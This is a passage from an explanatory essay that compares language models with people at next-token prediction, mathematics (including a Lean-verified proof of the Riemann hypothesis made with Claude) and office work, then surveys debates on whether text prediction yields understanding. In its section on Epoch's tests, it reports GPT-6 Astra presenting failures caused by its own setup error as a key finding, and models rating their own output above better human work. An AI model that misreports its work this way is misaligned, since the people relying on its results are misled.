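An effect of frequency shows that the training text influences an answer, but it doesn't rule out other influences. A person reading smudged handwriting uses the shapes of the letters and a sense of what people usually write, and will sometimes read "own" where the writer put "owl". Filling gaps with likely words is sensible, and it causes errors only when the correct word is an unlikely one. GPT-4's errors with a shift of 13 look much like this, but its errors with a shift of 10 don't, because the letters had almost no influence on those answers.

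Psychologists have found similar effects in people. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. Other studies found that people do better on a task they have practiced than on a similar new one.

The people who tried the questions for *Humanity's First Exam* sometimes gave the familiar answer, as the models did. Asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty. People were right 80 percent of the time across the 315 original questions, including some that the researchers later dropped as too hard for people. They found images easiest and symbol tasks hardest, the reverse of the pattern for the models.

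McCoy and colleagues expect frequency to matter less for people than for models on tasks like theirs, because a person can decode a cipher letter by letter and ignore whether the result is plausible. They did not test people on the same ciphers and lists.

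## Models compared with people at prediction, mathematics and work

Calling a language model superintelligent implies that it outperforms capable people, so testing the claim requires comparing models and people on the same tasks. The most direct comparison is on predicting text, which is what base models are trained to do.

### Guessing the next token

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a person to guess a text one character at a time and gave the right answer after each wrong guess. The person got 89 of 129 characters right, or 69 percent. In a second version, the person kept guessing until each character was right, and Shannon recorded only the number of guesses. An identical twin who guessed in exactly the same way could rebuild the text from those numbers, so they carry the same information as the text. From their frequencies, Shannon estimated that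 English has an entropy of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character for a guesser who has seen the previous 100. (Bits measure entropy and loss with logarithms to base 2.)

At about four characters per token, that range is 2.4 to 5.2 bits per token. Researchers often convert such figures into perplexity, which is 2 raised to the number of bits, or the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. Shannon's range corresponds to a perplexity between 5 and 37. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues measured perplexities of about 12 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and about 29 for a model with 125 million. Both figures fall inside Shannon's range, so his estimate would be too wide to show whether people or models predict better even if the texts had been the same.

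A 2020 presentation put people well ahead of GPT-3, with a perplexity of 12 compared with 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human various sentences sounded but did not predict any text. The figure came from fitting a curve to the ratings for some weak models and extending it far beyond the data.

They therefore had 60 people guess each next token in random passages from web pages, with a website revealing the token after each guess. The participants were right on 29 percent of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time on the same text, and even the model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent. Unfamiliar tokens may have held people back, since the gap narrowed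 considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

Training rewards good probabilities, though, and people can't state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. In a second experiment, 54 people saw the actual next token beside one that a small version of GPT-2 had generated, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Each answer gives a ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, and enough of these ratios would give a person's probability for the correct token. In the earlier example about Germany, "Bonn" was 0.36 times as likely as "Berlin", and "Paris" was 0.13 times as likely. Those ratios plus 1 for "Berlin" itself add up to 1.49, so the probability of "Berlin" is 1 divided by 1.49, or 0.67. By this method, people did worse than the small GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

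This second result is less secure because it rests on 120 passages, people could choose from only 11 probabilities between 1 and 99 percent, and some found the scoring confusing. Shlegeris and colleagues think that part of the gap comes from people's difficulty in expressing probabilities, not from their knowledge of language. But people also did worse than the models in the guessing game, which didn't require probabilities.

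GPT-2 would already have counted as "superintelligent autocomplete" in 2019 if the phrase meant only a machine that beats people at autocomplete, yet it wrote far less coherently than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including differences in wording that no reader cares about. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that better prediction doesn't rule out poor planning.

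Averaging over tokens also gives little weight to the cases where understanding matters most. Suppose one token in a thousand gives the outcome of an experiment, and an expert is certain of it while a model gives it a probability of 1 percent. The expert's loss on that token is lower by 4.6 (in natural logarithms), but this lowers the expert's average loss by only 0.0046. The model could still have a lower average loss if it were slightly better at guessing commas and common phrases.

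### FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a more demanding comparison. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a test of difficult problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch released Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model of that name, reports a score of 98 percent. In September 2026, the outlet QbitAI reported the unrounded figure, 97.6 percent, and said the model had solved the one problem no earlier model could. Epoch then declared the tier saturated. But such a test can't show whether a model goes beyond human knowledge, because somebody had to know the answers to write it.

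Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 50,849,235 primes below a billion, and the true number is 50,847,534. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for a billion can be at most about 26,000, and this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

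On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's note about their work. Its timeline runs from a related announcement by OpenAI on 6 October to a proof on 16 November of the generalized hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions.

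Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated roots, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas from a simplified problem and steered the work toward a setting where they might apply to the primes. This led him and Claude to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain of length √X for primes up to X, which would mean more than 31,000 lifts for primes up to a billion. Alpöge writes that Claude left him in awe from about this stage and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

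The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. A file of that size might prove a slightly different statement, or pass only because of a fault in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out both within a day. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's file proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the file, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

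Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts of the proof compiled without errors and that its main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran the checks with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This doesn't weaken them, because the checkers are ordinary programs that give the same result whoever runs them.

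People can't yet learn much from the proof by reading it. Alpöge first said that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke, estimated about 60,000 pages, and guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary. He seems to have been right about that, because by 25 November there was a version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that it had also passed computer checks. Many mathematicians still doubt the value of proofs that nobody can follow. That is a serious concern for a field whose purpose is understanding, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

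### How much of the proof came from the model

The proof can't have been in Claude's training text, so it refutes the simplest version of the limits claim, that a system built on a next-token predictor can only rearrange what people have already worked out. It doesn't show that predicting text was enough, because Claude was also trained with rewards, the work involved a long search, Lean checked the result, and an exceptional mathematician chose the direction.

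*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) emphasizes these other contributions the most. In 2020, Marcus and Davis had concluded that GPT-3 learned correlations between words "and nothing more". Marcus now calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks people have misread it. As far as he can tell, current AI could not have found it alone, and a system with general intelligence wouldn't have needed Alpöge to guide it.

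Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. People gave it little except encouragement. It directed 60 sub-agents, copies of the model that each took on part of the work, and tried about 650 ideas that failed. It did not find a proof, but it improved a bound in a related problem from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic describes this improvement as an unintended byproduct that built on earlier mathematicians' work.

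Claude could therefore produce new mathematics with almost no guidance, but it proved the hypothesis only after Alpöge joined in. This fits Marcus's view that the guide was essential. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the model may have improved between August and November, and OpenAI's October announcement gave the second attempt a starting point that the first lacked. Claude's contribution also wasn't small just because it needed a guide, since mathematicians had guided each other's work toward this proof for more than 150 years without finding it.

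Two days after the proof's release, Marcus also wrote that, so far as he had heard, it introduced no new techniques or concepts. But in his note, Alpöge describes one of the two starting ideas as "new and shocking", and he expects the length of the chain to astonish other mathematicians. The Lean and Mathlib communities also look forward to explanations of the proof's new ideas.

The work relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in medicine or business. Mathlib contains over two million lines of formal mathematics that people wrote over many years. Lean also keeps errors from building up over a long proof, because it rejects faulty lines and the model can try again.

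However, Lean can only check proposed steps, and there are far too many possible steps for a program to find a proof by trying them at random. The model therefore has to assign higher probabilities to steps worth trying. Alpöge writes that he and Claude "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that they had the main ideas before Lean checked them. If so, Lean did more to let everyone trust the proof quickly than to help find it.

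Marcus compares the event to the 1997 chess match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that didn't generalize to much else. Two months earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used the same comparison to make nearly the opposite point. When OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion, he called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Scientific American takes this to mean a sea change in how people think about machine intelligence. Buckmaster also disputed the proof's origin, alleging that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denies all the allegations.

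The comparison with Deep Blue is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers letters. Marcus's point is stronger if he means that success in mathematics does not necessarily carry over to other subjects, even for a general model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky largely agrees with Marcus about why mathematics came first. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". They differ about how much can be tested outside mathematics. Marcus considers formal verification straightforward in mathematics and difficult elsewhere. Yudkowsky's prediction requires only a definite test, which programs and many machine-learning experiments have, and his main worry is that AI research can be tested too. DeepSeek's experience partly supports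 both views, because rewards worked well for code and mathematics but the company had no reliable reward for writing.

Yudkowsky also answers an older objection, that AI solves whichever famous problems happen to suit it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. In July, forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they still expected one around 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters don't update their forecasts regularly, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than those dates. Still, almost nobody expected one in 2026. Claude's estimate of the chance of a proof within a 40-day window was 0.05 percent.

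### Ordinary professional work

Marcus quotes the remark that proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. Models' test scores are less impressive for everyday work than for mathematics. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that it set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

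High scores on tests of office work can mislead too. OpenAI worked with hundreds of experts to build one such test, GDPval, from realistic tasks in many occupations. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5.2 soon matched the experts on it, but that AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

In October 2026, Epoch therefore tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would set for an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average.

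Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65 percent of the way to automation. The models may have met mostly the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece. GPT-6 Astra, asked to run a small trial experiment on other models, allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow, but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. A human designer given the same task made a simple, clear one.

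A second round in November included newer models and had a similar outcome. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of benchmarks. A model can average 82 percent and still fail every task. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one 82 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 14 percent of the time.

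The models came closest to matching people when the job was well defined. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

This last tendency helps explain why progress is slower on open-ended work. If a problem has a checkable answer, a model can make many attempts and a program can pick out a correct one. If a model writes 100 drafts of a research article, somebody has to read and judge them all. A model could do the judging, but if it rates its own work above better work by a person, it will pick the wrong drafts. Developers who used such judgments to reward a model in training would also strengthen the tendencies they want to remove.

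A model also gets less warning of its mistakes on open-ended tasks. An invalid step in Lean produces an error message, but when GPT-6 Astra set its token limit too low, the experiment still ran and produced numbers. Only someone who wondered why so many answers were missing would have found the fault. Marcus and Yudkowsky would both expect this contrast, since they link AI's recent successes to testing.

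The absence of any passes in Epoch's study slightly overstates the models' weakness. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a task that involved making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that job. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will always fail the tasks that remain, however many jobs they take over. The tasks also come from a single research organization, so they provide little evidence about work such as bookkeeping or customer service, where the requirements may be easier to write down. Epoch's results do show that in late 2026 the best models still fell short of competent employees at some ordinary professional tasks, in the same month that one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

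## Whether prediction from text can amount to understanding

A skeptic can accept that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still deny that it understood any of the proof. No test score refutes that denial, because the dispute is partly about what understanding is. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers were split, with about half agreeing that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense.

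### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the best-known recent argument that it could not (NLU stands for natural language understanding). In outline:

1. Meaning is a link between words and something outside language.
2. A language model's training text contains only words.
3. Therefore, a model can't learn meaning from that text.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a set of pairs, each consisting of an expression and the communicative intent a speaker uses it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. The paper argues that training text supplies only the expressions, so adding more of it does not supply the intents.

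Their illustration has two English speakers on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying to one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well. When she sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply acceptably with "Cool idea, great job!", which followed similar messages in the past. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never encountered a stick or a bear.

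The argument has two well-known earlier versions. In John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers are fluent, but he doesn't understand them, and Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning. A common reply is that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man, who is only one part of it, doesn't. In 1990, Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary finds each unknown word defined only by other unknown words, so he argued that at some point the symbols have to connect to perception.

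Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. Bender and Koller instead predict that the octopus will eventually fail, and this prediction has not held up well. They gave the bear message to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also reasoned that a system without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, since people can always say something new. But a network can compute its outputs from a representation of the situation rather than memorizing them, as Othello-GPT did with boards that no legal game can reach.

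The rest of the argument doesn't depend on what a model can do. Bender and Koller consider a program that learns to translate from separate collections of text in two languages. If it became as accurate as other translation programs, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. By the same reasoning, success at any other task would show only that the task didn't require understanding. Their conclusion about meaning is therefore very hard to refute, but for the same reason it can't support the claim that text predictors will hit a limit.

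Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, broadens her criticism, arguing that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and began as a marketing term in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. She objects that it groups protein folding, chess, translation and chatbots, which are separate systems built for separate purposes, and so creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. She also considers claims of general "natural language understanding" unsupported. In an interview with Gulan Media (2026), she described what language models automate as "mimicry of how people use language". Her objection to grouping is fair for chess programs and protein models but weaker for language models, because even GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and unscramble words with the same parameters.

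### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that meaning comes from a link to things outside language. People understand "justice" and "aphid-sized accordion", though neither refers to an object anyone could point to. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to particular objects. A stamp could be a piece of glass, just a barcode or, among intelligent ants, a pheromone. People recognize these as stamps without having considered them all in advance, because a stamp is roughly whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. In this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning is mainly its connections to other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery.

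A model could learn these connections from text because people's concepts shape what they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They conclude that researchers can't use a model's training objective or architecture to determine what it means by a word, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe two studies of what language models learn from text. Abdou and colleagues found that text-only models arrange color words much as people perceive the colors. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" or "north", in a grid made of text. It then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. So GPT-3 had already learned how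 the directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to apply them to a particular grid.

The strongest objection is that relations between words don't determine what the words are about. An unlabeled street plan shows how the streets connect, but not which town they are in. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues similarly against Piantadosi and Hill that a language model learns patterns in how people describe the world, not patterns in the world itself. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) discusses a proof by Merrill and colleagues that a learner can reproduce relations of meaning from assertions alone if the language is transparent enough, which roughly means that each expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs. But ordinary words such as "I" and "here" don't meet this condition, and without it the task can become impossible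 for any computer.

If the relations among words are detailed enough, however, they may fit only one set of things in the world. Piantadosi and Hill point out that programs can match words across two languages without being given any translations, using only the relations among the words in each. Harnad's dictionary reader could do the same if she already knew English. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for images: researchers can map a text model's representations onto a vision model's accurately enough to find the right visual concept. It concludes that text contains "implicit grounding". But researchers build this map using both models, and the text model has no access to the vision model. The result is good evidence that text contains much of the structure of the visible world, but not that a text model can itself connect that structure to anything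 visible.

Piantadosi and Hill accept part of this. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, so the octopus lacks only part of the meaning of "coconut". On this view, understanding comes in degrees, and some of a model's gaps are odd. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models that could name a celebrity's parent often couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent. The same models easily reversed such facts when they were in the prompt, so the models grasped the relation but had stored the facts in a form they could use in only one direction.

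### Reference inherited from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that words need a link to the world to refer, but deny that each speaker has to make that link. Suppose that ants crawling in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student named Luke sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants' pattern means nothing, but Luke's message makes a false claim about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and it can only do so if it refers to Peano.

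Luke's only real belief about Peano is this mistake, which he got from one sentence. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism, a standard view in the philosophy of language, on which the word refers to Peano because Luke learned it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Likewise, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say false things about elms. A model's training text consists of words with this kind of history, so its words can refer to Peano, elms or bears even though the model has had no contact with them.

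Mandelkern and Linzen therefore ask whether a language model belongs to a community of speakers. Membership might require a speaker to intend their words to refer to the same things that others use them to refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this requirement can't be demanding, since small children refer successfully without thinking about reference, but they leave open whether a model can meet it.

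A more serious difficulty is that a machine can produce meaningful text just by copying it. A photocopied page of a biography still refers to Shakespeare, even if a faulty machine made the copy by accident. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use such cases to argue that text can have meaning derived entirely from its human sources. They extend the argument to new sentences with a program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another name from its data. The program might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new, false and meaningful. If a program this simple can produce words that refer, reference is no evidence of understanding. Mandelkern and Linzen's reply may therefore show that a model's words have meaning without showing that the model understands them.

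Lederman and Mahowald then describe a case that the comparison with a library explains poorly. A language model can invent something, name it, and keep using the name for it. No earlier text used the name that way, so the model can't have copied the reference. The simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to its invention. According to interpretationism, a theory held by the philosopher Daniel Dennett among others, a system has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behavior well, so such names would be evidence that the model has them. Someone who rejects interpretationism can still accept the explanation, but only as a useful way to predict the model's behavior.

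### Images, tools and checked results

Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict text, which no longer describes most chat models. They imagined training a model on all the Java code published on GitHub and then asking it to run a program. They argued that code alone doesn't show what running it does, but conceded that the model would have "partial grounding" if the code included tests listing inputs and expected outputs, and the developers equipped the model to use them. Developers now reward models for code that passes tests, so by this standard current models have some grounding, at least for code.

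Many models also receive images and act through tools. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on its use of the word "delete". They add that this feedback mostly arrives as text in the context and changes the parameters only if developers train on it. They know of no test of whether acting this way changes how a model represents meaning.

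Searle anticipated the appeal to cameras, replying that a camera attached to the room would just give the man more symbols he didn't understand. But a brain also receives only nerve signals, so by the same reasoning it wouldn't understand anything either. A better objection is that current models connect words to images less reliably than to other words. In the 2026 test of elementary questions, most wrong answers came from misreading an image.

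It is also doubtful that thinking always requires senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) imagines a being that has never had senses or mental images and thinks only about arithmetic, perhaps proving that there are infinitely many primes. He finds nothing in the science of concepts that rules out such a being. The concept of red may depend partly on sight, but it is much less plausible that the concept of two does. He accepts that a being without senses couldn't have certain thoughts. His claim about language models is only that a lack of senses wouldn't show that they can't think. If he is right, the octopus argument is weakest for mathematics, where language models have had their most striking success.

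### Using language

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, argues that language models should be judged by what they can do with language, such as inferring what people think, coordinating with them and persuading them. Some linguists had faulted ChatGPT for failing to draw a sentence's structure according to a particular theory of grammar. Lupyan answers that his five-year-old can't do this either, but uses language very well. He calls the parrot label "an insult to people's intelligence", because it implies that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users can't tell competent language from parroting.

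The number of users is the weakest part of his case. Bender and Koller mention ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966 that people became attached to even though they knew it was a program. They argue that listeners are so used to finding intentions behind words that they imagine them when there are none. They also dispute his sense of "use", because for them using language means conveying intentions to real people, and the pattern of words in a collection of text is only a trace of that.

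Lupyan's standard still has the advantage that people can test it. They can check whether a model uses language in his sense by seeing whether it persuades, coordinates and follows new instructions. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a strange failure from a 2025 study, in which models correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it. In people, the ability to explain something and the ability to use it normally go together, so a definition is good evidence of understanding. A language model can have one ability without the other, so testers have to check each separately.

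In "Talking About Large Language Models" (2022), Murray Shanahan warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to assume that a model has other human abilities too. If someone asks a model who first walked on the moon, he wrote, they are really asking which words are likely to follow in human text. He accepted "knows" and "believes" as convenient shorthand but thought that real belief requires more, including the ability to check a statement against the world and revise it. His paraphrase describes a base model well but a chat model less well, because a chat model no longer just estimates human text. With a search tool, a chat model can also do some of the checking he required.

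Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, proposes that using a human word is misleading when it implies abilities a system lacks, and that refusing to use it is misleading when this implies the system lacks abilities it has. People don't usually object to saying that a forklift lifts things. He observes that critics who say a model can't "really think" often conclude that it can't plan or discover anything, and evidence can refute those claims.

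Masley also separates understanding from consciousness, using the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience feels like from the inside. Access consciousness is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once, which an outsider could in principle describe completely. A machine could have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness, and Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on either. The Chinese room tends to blur the line between understanding and consciousness, because readers imagine being the man, notice that they wouldn't feel they understood Chinese, and conclude that there is no understanding. Whether a language model feels anything is a separate question that neither the octopus argument nor the replies to it resolve.

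### Are people predictors too?

Defenders of language models often say that people are also prediction machines. The theory behind this is predictive coding, which Scott Alexander used to compare people with models. In this theory, according to *A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification*, the brain constantly predicts its input at several levels, from sounds through words to meanings. At each level it compares the prediction with the incoming signal, and the difference, called the prediction error, affects the levels above and below. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, adds that in this theory the brain learns by using these errors to improve later predictions, much as neural networks do.

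Researchers have looked for support in brain recordings. They give a language model the same text that a person reads or hears, fit a linear formula that predicts the person's brain activity from the model's internal vectors, and test the formula on new text. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this with 43 language models in 2021. Because brain recordings are noisy, researchers report how much of the explainable variation (the part that isn't noise) a model captures. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives a figure close to 100 percent for the strongest models. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain's language system is built for prediction.

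In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues first had 50 people go through a transcript of a 30-minute podcast and guess each of its 5,113 words. The average guess was right 28 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for always guessing "the". This is very close to the 29 percent that Shlegeris and colleagues found for people guessing tokens on web pages. The group's most common guess was right for about 37 percent of the words, and GPT-2's top guess for about 36 percent. How predictable people found each word also correlated strongly with the probability GPT-2 gave it (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

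Nine patients with epilepsy, who had electrodes on their brains, listened to the podcast without trying to guess the next word. At 160 of the electrodes, the activity reflected which word the patient was hearing. The match between the words' vectors and the activity peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but it was above chance as early as 800 milliseconds before. When GPT-2 guessed wrong, activity before the word began matched its guess, and activity afterward matched the spoken word. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain, like GPT-2, continuously predicts the next word.

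The early signal could also arise because neighboring words in speech carry information about each other. Someone who hears "Statue of" is probably about to hear "Liberty", so brain activity that reflects only "Statue of" will also correlate with "Liberty". Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this by running the same analysis on two things that can't predict: a fixed set of vectors for the current word, and a description of the current sound. Both showed the same apparent signs of prediction. A common correction, which removes information about neighboring words, didn't solve the problem. The result with GPT-2's wrong guesses may have the same cause, because GPT-2 bases each guess on the preceding words, so even a wrong guess is related to them.

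The overall match between models and brains may not come from prediction either. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth argue that a model trained to predict words learns features of language that are useful for many purposes. A brain that uses language for any of those purposes could have similar features. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites two findings that fit this account. Models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions, although the larger models predicted better. Some of the match also remained after researchers controlled for how well the models predicted. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) concludes that prediction may contribute to the match but isn't the only possible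 explanation.

None of this rules out prediction in the brain. Many studies have found stronger brain responses about 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word, and people read such words more slowly. But human prediction may differ from a language model's. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) used brain scans of 304 people listening to stories. A model's match with the scans improved when the researchers added information about words further ahead, which suggested to them that the brain predicts over several timescales at once. This evidence also comes from fitting model vectors to brain activity, so the same caution applies.

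If the brain learns entirely by prediction, then a system can learn that way and still understand, so critics can't infer a lack of understanding from the training objective alone. But a child predicts sights, sounds and the effects of her own movements as well as words, so her understanding is not a counterexample to Bender and Koller's objection, which is to learning from text alone.
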